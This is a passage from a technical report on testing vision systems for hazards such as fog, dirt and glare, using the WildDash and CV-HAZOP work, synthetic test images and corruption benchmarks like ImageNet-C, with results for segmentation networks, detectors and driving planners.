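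Further training more than halved the impact of coverage and underexposure but hardly changed that of the windscreen. A plausible reason is that a network can learn what a snowy road looks like, but training can't recover the part of the scene hidden by a raindrop on the glass.

Zendel's team takes the higher p-values of the further-trained network as a sign that it generalises better, which is partly fair, since every impact above zero became smaller. But a high p-value can also mean that there are too few images. If the hidden set has the same mix as the whole dataset, it contains about 15 images with severe particles, and the network still lost about 15% on those. Severe distortion probably occurs in only one hidden image, so the 0% impact for distortion is not evidence that the network can handle lens distortion. The first edition included some artificially distorted frames, but the team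 left these out of WildDash 2 to keep it realistic.

### Scores and remaining hazards in 2026

The WildDash website was still online in August 2026. Its organisers limit each team to three submissions, which makes it hard to tune a network to the hidden images by trial and error.

Most of the high scores for semantic segmentation date from the 2022 Robust Vision Challenge, a competition in which a single network has to do well on several datasets. The table shows six entries from the WildDash 2 ranking, as reproduced in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022). All scores are mIoU in per cent.

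| Entry | Ordinary images | Negative images | Meta average | Average hazard impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIX6D | 51.2 | 40.8 | 48.5 | 8% |
| FAN_NV | 50.8 | 34.4 | 47.5 | 8% |
| UNIV_CNP | 51.6 | 29.0 | 46.9 | 6% |
| UniSeg | 41.7 | 34.8 | 39.4 | 13% |
| MSeg | 38.7 | 24.7 | 35.2 | 12% |
| EffPS | 35.7 | 20.4 | 32.2 | 8% |

The negative tests determine the order at the top. UNIV_CNP has the best score on ordinary images and the smallest hazard impact, but it ranks third of these six because it finds too much familiar content in images unrelated to driving. FAN_NV, which won the 2022 challenge overall, needed 64 data-centre processors and nine training datasets (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *1st Place Solution of The Robust Vision Challenge (RVC) 2022 Semantic Segmentation*), but still did worse than MIX6D on the negative images.

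A network can score well on WildDash without training on its images. *MSeg* (2021) reports a then-record meta average of 48.3 on the first edition for a network trained without any WildDash images. MSeg's score on WildDash 2 is 13 points lower, partly because of the new classes. For example, MSeg merges road markings with other labels, as *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022) points out. That paper introduced UniSeg, which was also trained without WildDash 2 images.

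Progress since 2022 seems modest, at least among networks tested on WildDash. *Automated Label Unification for Multi-Dataset Semantic Segmentation with GNNs* (2024) reports state-of-the-art results on WildDash 2, with the clearest gains on the negative images. In April 2026, Wizwand's *WildDash*, an index of benchmark results, listed 50 as the best meta average but did not specify which edition of the benchmark it was for.

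On 1 April 2026, WildDash's panoptic leaderboard listed only three entries, with overall PQ scores of 27.8%, 27.4% and 24.2%. The organisers trained the top two as baselines, and they describe the leading one as "not a proper submission" on the page for *seamseg_rvcsubset*. The better of the two networks in the 2022 paper is not listed.

The windscreen reduces these three networks' scores the most on average, by 39%, 39% and 33%. Particles come next, at 22%, 42% and 29%, followed by underexposure at 24%, 28% and 20%. Overexposure had by far the largest impact in 2018 but now causes losses of only 7% to 15%. The networks, the scoring and the images have all changed since then, so it is unclear whether newer networks cope better with glare or a few unusual images produced the earlier result. These results do not show how the strongest vision models of 2026 would perform, because researchers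 have not entered them.

A small impact also doesn't prove that a network is safe in bad conditions, because the measure is relative. In the semantic ranking, the average hazard lowers the scores of both EffPS and MIX6D by 8%, but EffPS starts from 35.7 on ordinary images and MIX6D from 51.2. An engineer choosing between them would need their actual scores on the affected images, but the leaderboard gives only the impacts.

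## Making test images for hazards that datasets lack

WildDash takes its hazards from existing dashcam videos. Other hazards are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, and public videos seldom come with ground truth, so testers have to make images of the missing hazards themselves.

A catalogue entry then serves as an informal specification. HID 916, one of the missing stereo tests that Zendel and colleagues listed, describes dust or dried mud on one lens that leaves part of the image out of focus. The entry specifies what must be visible and that only one of the two cameras is affected, but not how much of the lens the mud covers, what lies behind it or which output would be acceptable. The tester has to decide these points and write them down, since a speck of mud and a half-covered lens both fit the entry.

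There are four ways to produce the image, and they suit different hazards.

| Route | Suitable hazards | Ground truth | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging the scene | Mirrors, dirty or wet glass, lamps in view | Measured, or taken from a clean image of the same scene | Cost, danger, weather that nobody can order |
| Rendering a 3D scene | Exact arrangements of objects, near-collisions | Exact, from the 3D model | Surfaces and light may look wrong |
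| Altering a photograph | Fog, noise, blur, swapped colours | Inherited from the photograph | The photograph lacks some of the necessary information |
| Generating with a learned model | Snow cover, wet roads, night | Inherited, if the objects stay in place | The model may change the scene |

Staging is the obvious choice for HID 719, which needs a camera and two parallel mirrors. It also works well for mud on a lens. The tester fixes the camera in front of a static scene, takes one image with a clean lens and another with a dirty one, and uses the ground truth of the first for both.

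Weather is harder to stage, even on a test track with sprinklers. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes three criteria for artificial rain. The mix of drop sizes should resemble natural rain, the whole set-up should correspond to one stable rainfall intensity, and the sensors and algorithms should respond within the range seen in real rain. The third criterion seems the most important for a perception test, because sprinklers could produce realistic drops over the first 30 metres of road and still leave the view beyond that unrealistically clear.

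### Rendering scenes with VITRO

VITRO, the tool chain from the CV-HAZOP group, renders test images. The tester writes a domain model, which describes the objects that can occur, their surfaces, the rules that relate them, the lighting, the weather and the cameras. Generators supply variants of object families such as clouds or cups. The tester then selects the catalogue entries that matter for the application. According to VITRO's own description, the software either builds a hazard into the scene as an extra constraint or automatically checks whether it occurs in the generated scenes. For a row of lamps on one epipolar line (HID 12), the constraint would set the lamps' spacing and alignment.

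Every free quantity in the domain model, such as an object's position or a lamp's intensity, adds a dimension to the space of possible scenes. Eight quantities with ten values each give 100 million combinations. VITRO therefore samples a limited number of points. Because purely random points tend to clump and leave holes, it uses low-discrepancy sampling, which spreads the points so that no large region stays empty.

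Some of the sampled scenes still look almost alike, so VITRO groups similar candidate views and renders only representatives of each group. It groups them by properties of the scene, such as how much of a certain object is visible. The poster on the EMC2 project's website warns that comparing local pixel features can easily produce unwanted results. For example, two images that differ only by one distant pedestrian have nearly identical pixels but test different things.

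The software calculates each pixel's depth and label from the 3D scene, even on reflective and transparent surfaces, where real stereo datasets often lack ground truth. The calculated ground truth is exact only for the modelled scene, however, and objects missing from the domain model never appear in a test.

A rendered test can also show that a suspected hazard is harmless. AIT's later poster *VITRO* describes a test of an early version of Zero Gravity 3D, a Spanish system that inspects the shape of production parts by photographing them in free fall. The testers varied the parts' shapes, positions and materials and measured the error of the reconstructed surface. Reflections and materials made no difference, but complex shapes made the results worse.

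*An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing* describes a larger trial, in which Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested a prototype that warns pilots of other aircraft. Their domain model allowed up to three flying objects, chosen from six types ranging from an Airbus to a flock of geese, with six skies and three kinds of ground. A logic program checked each sampled scene against rules, for example that planes don't fly backwards.

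To look for false alarms, the team rendered flights with no other aircraft in view. Eighteen combinations of sky and ground, with five flight paths each and 40 frames per path, gave 3,600 frames. Most false alarms occurred over cities. In the tests with aircraft, the prototype never detected the geese. It also had trouble with a slow hot-air balloon, because the prototype treated anything that filled most of the image as background.

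### Fog from a formula

Fog (HID 183) suits the third route, because its main effect depends on little more than distance. Droplets scatter part of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. For each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−b × d)

J is the pixel in the clear image and I is the same pixel in fog. A is the airlight, the brightness and colour of the fog. The object is at distance d, and the fog has density b. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

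*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses this model in a program called Clear2Fog. The user enters a visibility instead of b. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which t falls to 5%, so exp(−b × visibility) = 0.05, and b is about 3 ÷ visibility.

With a visibility of 100 metres, b is 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, t is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. Suppose a pedestrian there wears a dark coat with a brightness of 0.1, in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.5, and the airlight is 0.8. In fog, the coat has a brightness of 0.64 and the wall 0.73. Fog reduces the difference between them from 0.40 to 0.09, which is 22% of the original. The airlight adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect the difference.

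Changing b gives the graded series that Zendel and colleagues asked for in 2017. The table shows how much contrast remains at three distances for each of the five visibilities in Mohamed and Huang's mixed dataset.

| Visibility | b per metre | At 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.010 | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 74% | 47% | 22% |
| 150 m | 0.020 | 67% | 37% | 14% |
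| 100 m | 0.030 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such series to find the conditions in which vehicle detectors fail. They added fog to all 7,481 labelled images in KITTI's object detection set in nine steps, from no fog to b = 0.06, and combined it with computed darkness, rain and snow. A detector passed a setting if its F1 score was at least 0.65. F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses.

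YOLO11s scored highest on the unaltered, clear-weather images, with 0.782 compared with 0.734 for Faster R-CNN and 0.699 for RT-DETR-L. But at a visibility of 100 metres and the darkest setting, it scored 0.643 and failed, while the other two passed with 0.663 and 0.667. In slightly better light, YOLO11s fell below the pass limit at a visibility of about 107 metres. Unlike a single foggy photograph, this test gives a manufacturer a visibility figure to compare with weather reports.

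The same method can also test the combinations of hazards that the stereo audits left out. Three effects with nine levels each give 729 settings. Li and colleagues' program, ALONSO, estimates which settings the detector passes and which it fails, then chooses the next test that should reduce uncertainty the most. It stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misclassified at most 5% of the passing settings and at most 5% of the failing ones. The other two runs each missed one failing setting out of only six or thirteen, so ALONSO is least reliable where failures are rare.

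### What the fog formula leaves out

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph doesn't contain. Mohamed and Huang estimate it with a network called Depth Pro. In their test, its estimates were within 25% of the true distance for about 81% of pixels. If the network estimates that an object 50 metres away is at 62.5 metres, the object keeps 15% of its contrast instead of 22%. They rejected a method that was more accurate at short range because it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would have left the sky too clear.

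A program that samples the airlight from a clear sky produces blue fog, but real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 photographs of real daytime fog, so they made the airlight grey and kept its brightness within the range they found.

The basic fog formula assumes that fog is uniform, so it can't produce a thick patch of mist that looks like a solid object. It also uses a single airlight value for the whole image, so it can't reproduce a night scene where fog glows around a street lamp and stays dark elsewhere. Sensor noise is also wrong, because the formula weakens the noise in the clear photograph along with the scene, whereas a real camera adds noise after the fog has dimmed the scene. The image also keeps the traffic of a clear day, although fewer people drive or walk in fog.

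Labels kept from the original images can cause a less obvious error. Mohamed and Huang kept the original boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in every foggy image, as Li and colleagues did for vehicles. At a visibility of 50 metres, a car 100 metres away keeps about 0.25% of its contrast, so even the difference between black and white shrinks to less than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The car has disappeared, but the detector is still penalised for missing it. A tester should remove such labels or treat the region as a negative test case.

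If a vehicle uses lidar as well as cameras, the laser data needs fog that matches the fog in the images. Clear2Fog weakens each laser pulse on the way out and back, and it adds phantom points where the droplets return more light than the object does.

### Dirt, flare and raindrops

A simple formula for dirt on a lens has the same form as the one for fog:

I = J × (1 − m) + S × m

Here m is the opacity of the dirt at that pixel, and S is the light that the dirt scatters into the camera. Unlike t, m depends on position in the image, not on distance to the object. The patches need soft edges because dirt on the lens is far out of focus. For HID 916, the tester alters one image of a stereo pair and replaces S with a blurred copy of the scene. For HID 926, the tester adds about the same amount of dirt to both images, but in different places. The tester can raise m in steps to make a series of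 images with increasingly opaque dirt while the depth of the scene stays the same.

Flare adds light to the original image J, so the test image is I = J + g × F, with values capped at the brightest the camera can record. F is the pattern of the flare and g is its strength. For HID 1105, in which reflections between lenses create a copy of an object, F is a displaced copy of the bright parts of the scene. Choosing g is difficult because the sun and a white van may both have the maximum value in the photograph, which then doesn't show how much brighter the sun was.

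Raindrops on a windscreen are harder to simulate, because each drop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens, showing an upside-down view that includes things outside the photograph. Spraying water on a real windscreen is easier and produces more convincing images.

In the catalogue's terms, falling rain affects both the particles in the medium and the reflectance of the road. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds streaks, wet surfaces and puddles to the Cityscapes validation images at ten levels of intensity. For sensor effects, the Natural Robustness Toolkit can alter real images to match a particular camera and plot how a model's performance changes, according to the toolkit's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*.

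### Images from learned models

Hand-written rules are poor at simulating snow on the ground and nightfall, which change almost every surface in a scene. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared two rule-based programs with four general-purpose image generators. Each edited 40 clear daytime road images to show fog, rain, snow or night. Three vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, judged whether the new conditions looked convincing and whether the scene was otherwise unchanged.

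The judges accepted 94.8% of the images from the best generator, Qwen, and 26.3% of those from the better rule-based program. The two rule-based programs did better on fog, where the judges accepted about 62% and 64% of their images. The judges rejected 7% of real rain images and 8% of real snow images, so the scores are better for ranking the methods than for measuring realism. One judge, Gemini, accepted 99% of the real images but only 44% of the altered ones, and the researchers had no human ratings to show which judge was right.

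For a test image, the reasons for rejection matter more than the rate. Nearly all the judges' rejections of images from the rule-based program imgaug were only because the image looked artificial. For Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, 67% and 74% of rejections respectively were only because the scene had changed, or roughly 3% and 11% of all judgements. A tester who reuses the original labels for such images will score some correct answers as errors.

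Video generators trained on driving footage face the same problem. Researchers call them driving world models, though they are unrelated to the world model that a vehicle's planner uses. In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one mostly on real videos of bad weather. It can add tyre spray, drops on the windscreen and moving wipers, which are hard to produce with a formula.

To keep the labels valid, they rewarded the generator when lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles stayed where they were. The average IoU between these objects before and after the weather change rose from 0.54 to 0.69. The training reward was the same kind of measure, which makes the improvement less impressive. An average of 0.69 is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect harmless shifts (a lane marking 10 pixels wide that moves sideways by two pixels has an IoU of 0.67) or pedestrians that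 vanished.

Neural scene reconstruction gives the tester more control. WeatherEdit, for example, rebuilds a recorded drive as a 3D scene and adds simulated rain or snow, so the tester can set the intensity. When Ning and colleagues compared it with their own model, RealWeather, WeatherEdit's videos looked less realistic and changed the structure of the scene more. But they list imprecise control of the weather as a limitation of RealWeather, and a tester needs precise control to make a series of images with graded intensity.

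Some researchers check the generated images automatically. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) edits images with diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, and uses a "semantic validator" to detect edits that change the road. Without such a check, a failure may come from a flaw in the generated image rather than from the hazard. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) reports that 6.58% of its generated images made an object detector fail, which would be five of the 76 images in its similarity analysis. Some of its images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects, so a person has to inspect each failure before attributing it to the hazard.

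### Whether synthetic failures predict real ones

Much of the evidence for synthetic images concerns training. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes a network that reached an mIoU of 78.57% on real images of bad conditions, although all the bad-weather images in its training set were synthetic. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on synthetic fog and then on real fog. With the usual settings, these detectors did worse than detectors trained on real fog alone. A tenfold higher learning rate turned this into a gain of at most 0.0117 in mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1. The gain could easily be chance, because the real test set had only about 170 images and they ran each setting only once.

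Such results don't show that the images are suitable for testing. Training on crude images can make a network more robust simply by adding variety, but a crude test image can make a good network fail because of flaws in the image rather than the hazard it depicts. Mohamed and Huang's participants preferred Clear2Fog's images to those of an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but this shows only that the new fog looks better, not that it is realistic enough for testing.

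A more relevant comparison is *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), which covers drone images and includes a test of four models on road debris. All four scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, but ranked in the same order. The best model came first in all 10,000 resamples of each set. The lower ranks were less stable, and when the researchers repeatedly drew 76 of the 200 synthetic images, the full order matched the real one 71% of the time. The models also failed in different patterns on the two sets. Synthetic images may therefore be good enough for choosing a model but less suitable for hazard testing, which is mainly about how models fail.

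Li and colleagues leave open whether their limits hold for natural weather on a new route. Even with computed weather, the limits vary from scene to scene. When ALONSO already had data from a drive, it correctly predicted 78% of the passes and failures on new images from that drive without testing the detector on them, and 82% after four tests. It still predicted a pass in 16% of the settings where the detector failed.

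Murschitz and colleagues checked their findings about the aircraft detector one by one. They recommend first comparing results on synthetic and real images and adjusting the synthetic ones until the algorithm behaves similarly on both, because adding haze to their rendered images reduced the false alarms over cities. This method needs real images of each condition, so it offers little assurance about a hazard that no dataset contains.

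The team reports that it could verify eight of its nine observations, either with real footage or from the detector's design. Real footage supports only about four of them, and for two of those the team had to use footage of houses in place of cities and mountains. Three others are supported by explanations based on the detector's design. For example, the detector missed geese because its noise filter removes small objects.

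The most convincing of the nine concerns slow objects, which the detector often missed in the rendered tests. The team then searched its recordings for a slow object and found a hovering drone that caused the same problem. Nobody had labelled that segment, a few hundred frames in gigabytes of video, because it hadn't seemed critical before the synthetic test.

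## The catalogue compared with image corruption benchmarks

Testers who use the catalogue choose a hazard first and then look for a way to produce it. Machine learning researchers who study robustness usually start with clean test images, apply a fixed set of computed distortions called image corruptions, and measure how much worse a model performs.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions from four groups:

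- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog, brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how well a model performs on distortions that were not in its training data.

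Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compare each model with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities

Suppose a new model and AlexNet have the following error rates on foggy images.

| Model | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
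| New model | 24% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 300 |
| AlexNet | 44% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

The new model's corruption error for fog is 300 ÷ 395, or 76%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error at each severity before dividing, which gives (300 − 120) ÷ (395 − 220), or 103%. The new model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but fog lowers its accuracy slightly more than it lowers AlexNet's.

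The real results for ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, are similar. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, and its relative mean corruption error was 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. The 76.7% is ResNet-50's error relative to an old network's, not the share of images it got wrong, so it can't show whether a model is good enough to use.

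### Driving scenes and depth

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to detection datasets, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. They averaged the detection score over all 75 corrupted versions, without using AlexNet as a baseline. The average precision of the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images to 12.2 on corrupted ones, a third of its clean score. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it kept half. Cityscapes contains many small objects, which may explain the difference.

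How much a corruption changes the pixels is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels and has a drastic effect.

For segmentation, Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, replaced the error rate in the formula with 1 − mIoU. They considered the ImageNet-C corruptions rather unrealistic and added three effects of their own: camera noise that is stronger in dark areas, blur calculated with lens design software, and lens distortion. The best version of their main network, DeepLabv3+, had an mIoU of 78.6% on clean Cityscapes images. Ordinary Gaussian noise reduced this to 14.9%, but the new camera noise only to 50.2%. Gaussian blur reduced it to 60.4%, and the calculated lens blur only to 76.4%. The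 old and new effects are not matched in strength, so realism may not be the only reason for these differences. Still, a network that does badly on noise in one benchmark may do tolerably well on it in another.

Most of the original corruptions also ignore distance. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern, unlike the distance-based fog model that testers use for driving scenes. A later set, 3D Common Corruptions, accounts for scene depth. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests object detectors with eight corruptions from this set, including fog, near and far focus, and blur from different camera movements.

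Depth seems to matter less for blur than one might expect. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), ResNet-50 classified 48% of images correctly under ordinary motion blur, 54% under the later set's blur for a camera moving across the scene, and 50% under its blur for a camera moving forwards.

### Where the corruptions fall in the catalogue

The mapping in the table is the author's own. It follows the catalogue's rule of listing a hazard where it first occurs and relies on the causes Hendrycks and Dietterich give for their corruptions.

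| CV-HAZOP location | Corruptions | Examples of hazards without a corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Brightness, contrast | Several lamps, patterned light, low sun in view |
| Medium | Snow, fog, elastic stretching | Smoke that filters colours, isolated patches of mist |
| Object | None | Missing texture, faded colours, unusual shapes |
| Objects | None | Occlusion, reflections of other objects, regular rows |
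| Optomechanics | Defocus, frosted glass, motion blur, zoom blur, frost | Ghost images, a crack in the lens |
| Electronics | Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | Swapped colours, the same image from both cameras |
| Algorithm | None | Wrong assumptions about the world |

Ten of the 15 corruptions concern the camera and three the medium. Three assignments are debatable. Frosted glass could be a window in the scene, contrast also depends on an object's colour, and elastic stretching has no stated physical cause, though shimmering air is the closest match. Moving these three would still leave "objects" and "algorithm" empty.

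The two corruptions classed under light sources change the whole image, so neither corresponds to a row of lamps. Snow and frost hide parts of the picture, but no corruption puts one object in front of another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) similarly criticises ImageNet-C for having no occlusions, translations or rotations.

The benchmarks also have no negative tests. Every image keeps its original label at every severity, so a model gets no credit for rejecting an image that is too damaged to use.

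The corruptions best cover hazards from the lens and the electronics, which public datasets cover worst. In the 2017 stereo audit, Zendel's team found images for only about a quarter of these hazards. Computed noise and blur could fill some of the gaps with little effort, for instance by defocusing one image of a stereo pair, but they would not cover a hazard such as a pedestrian reflected in a shop window.

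### Severity curves and causes

A corruption test isolates the effect of one distortion by comparing each damaged image with its own clean version, which WildDash can't do. It also provides far larger samples. The 500 Cityscapes validation images yield 2,500 test images for each corruption, while about 15 hidden WildDash 2 images show severe particles.

The severity levels let a tester plot performance against the strength of a distortion, and anyone with the same code can repeat the test. But the levels are arbitrary, so a manufacturer can't translate "fog, severity 3" into a visibility in metres.

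The catalogue gives a cause for each problem, but it has no images or severity scale and doesn't measure any model. A poor score under the contrast corruption could point to dim light, haze or a badly adjusted camera, which need different remedies. The catalogue lists these separately. An engineer can also use its gaps to decide which images to obtain next, whereas the list of 15 corruptions gives no basis for choosing a sixteenth. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose effects that are common in photographs rather than deriving them from a model of how vision works.

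Computed images also have their own errors. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that the motion blur in ImageNet-C comes only from straight-line movement. COCO-C, the corrupted version of COCO, leaves the labels unchanged, although blur makes the true edge of an object ambiguous. A detector that draws its box around the whole smear may therefore lose points for a reasonable answer.

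### Do corruption scores predict performance in natural conditions?

A corruption benchmark is useful for safety only if models that resist computed distortions also resist real ones. The largest early study found little sign of this. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They argued that a model with better clean accuracy usually does better everywhere, so they measured what they call effective robustness:

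effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from the model's clean accuracy

If models with 80% clean accuracy usually score 68% on a new test set, one with the same clean accuracy that scores 70% has an effective robustness of two points. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on corrupted images with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The correlation was only 0.24, so the corruption results accounted for about 6% of the variation in the ImageNetV2 results. Results on their other natural test sets were similar.

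None of those sets focuses on weather or image quality, so the study didn't really test the changes that the corruptions imitate. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and tested ten models on these and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. One model's published average for computed blur doesn't match its separate scores for the four kinds. The other nine rank in almost the same order on both tests, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped.

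The improvements were much smaller on the real photographs, though. The best training method reduced ResNet-50's error by 20 points on computed blur (from 65% to 45%) but by only 7 points on real blur (from 58.7% to 51.7%). A developer who relied on the corruption score would have picked the right model but expected about three times the improvement it achieved on real blur.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested changes that have no counterpart in ImageNet-C. A network that recognises clothing had a mean average precision of 41.2 on heavily occluded images, compared with 77.6 on ordinary test images. The best of eight attempted improvements reached only 43.2. A network that recognises shopfronts had an error rate of 27% in North America and 57% in France, and the training methods that help against corruptions hardly helped there. The mapping's rows for occlusion and unfamiliar objects are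 empty.

For driving scenes, the most direct evidence comes from *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025). The study tested segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, covering 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, on the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a dataset of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night. The table shows the correlations between the networks' mIoU scores on the synthetic corruptions and on ACDC. The last column, calculated from these correlations, is the share of the variation in the ACDC scores that the synthetic-corruption scores account for.

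| Real condition in ACDC | Computed corruption | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | Average of all 15 | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Fog | Frost | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Night | Brightness | 0.270 | 7% |

Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night contradict their conclusion, drawn from the overall correlation, that researchers do not need to photograph bad conditions. Computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did, so a corruption's name is an unreliable guide to what it tests. The poor match for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. None of the 15 corruptions corresponds to rain.

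The overall correlation of 0.759 probably also overstates the value of the corruptions. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, without the correction for clean accuracy that Taori and colleagues recommend, so some of the agreement may only mean that networks with high clean accuracy do well on both tests. Agnihotri and colleagues also used only one severity.

Michaelis and colleagues had already found in 2019 that training which raised scores on synthetic corruptions also helped in real snow and at night, but by much less. Adding images repainted in the style of artworks to the training data raised Faster R-CNN's score on corrupted Cityscapes images by 41%. When they repeated the training on BDD100k, a set of real driving videos, the gain was about 3% in snow and 5% at night. Their largest gain outside the corruption benchmark was in fog, but that fog was also synthetic.

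It therefore seems reasonable to use corruption scores to choose between models when the corruptions resemble the expected conditions, but not to estimate how well a model will do in those conditions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

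*SemSegBench & DetecBench* covers 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors. Performance on clean images has improved faster than performance on corrupted ones. Transformer-based segmentation models are clearly more robust to corruption than older convolutional networks, but even the strongest perform much worse on corrupted images than on clean ones.

Vision foundation models, large networks trained for use in many tasks, vary widely. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that five networks classified correctly in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*. ResNet-50 and DeiT are conventionally trained networks, included for comparison.

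| Network | Clean | Shot noise | Motion blur | Snow | Snow ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 56.3 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 55% |
| DeiT | 84.6 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 69.0 | 82% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 67.2 | 67.2 | 80% |
| CLIP | 68.3 | 44.1 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 56% |
| MAE | 67.6 | 34.5 | 27.7 | 25.9 | 38% |

DINOv2 is robust, but no more so than DeiT, and CLIP loses about as much in snow as ResNet-50. The label "foundation model" is therefore no evidence of robustness. The survey *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that snow caused larger losses than any other weather condition in segmentation models that combine vision and language, between 25% and 37%.

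Newer driving systems pass camera images to a vision-language model that plans the car's path directly. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measures the average distance between such a model's planned path and the reference path over the next three seconds. On clean images, the average error was 0.39 metres.

| Corruption | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.41 m | 0.42 m | 0.88 m |
| Brightness | 0.39 m | 0.44 m | 0.45 m |
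| Snow | 0.41 m | 0.46 m | 0.45 m |
| Fog | 0.39 m | 0.45 m | 0.47 m |
| Rain | 0.42 m | 0.39 m | 0.46 m |

Darkness looks like one of the milder problems at medium severity, but at the hard level it doubles the error, and the collision rate rises from 0.14% to 0.32%. A benchmark with only one severity level, or a checklist with only one dark image, could easily have missed this.

The small effect of the other corruptions is harder to interpret. On a straight road, a planner can produce a sensible path from the car's current speed and direction, even if it sees very little. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) describes a useful control in the DriveBench benchmark, which also tests models with text and no images. If a model does nearly as well without the images, its robustness to fog is only weak evidence that it perceives the scene well in fog.

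*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) addresses the same concern by measuring how much its planner relies on the camera. The planner, DriveBase+, scored 91.27 on clean images and averaged 90.78 under five corruptions. However, its visual part was trained on corrupted images, which Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against. Under seven corruptions not used in training, the planner averaged 89.66. This loss is still small, but it is more than three times the loss under the first five.

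The results also show that clean scores are a poor basis for choosing a planner. DriveBase+ led three competing models by 0.56 to 2.34 points on clean images, but by 4.30 to 5.39 points under strong blur and a strong change in brightness. The ranking of the three competitors also changed between conditions.

Tests are slowly filling the empty rows of the mapping. According to *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), researchers have tested SAM, a foundation model that outlines whatever object a user indicates, under local occlusion as well as the usual corruptions. For vehicles with several sensors, *GRAPE-Bench* lists benchmarks that corrupt the lidar data, the camera images or several sensor streams. It also lists ObsDriveBench, which uses camera, lidar and radar recordings from bad weather. Such recordings are better than computed corruptions in one respect, because real fog affects every sensor at once. A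 test that adds fog only to the camera images leaves the lidar data unaffected and makes the combined system look safer than it is.

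## Guidewords applied to what a perception system reports

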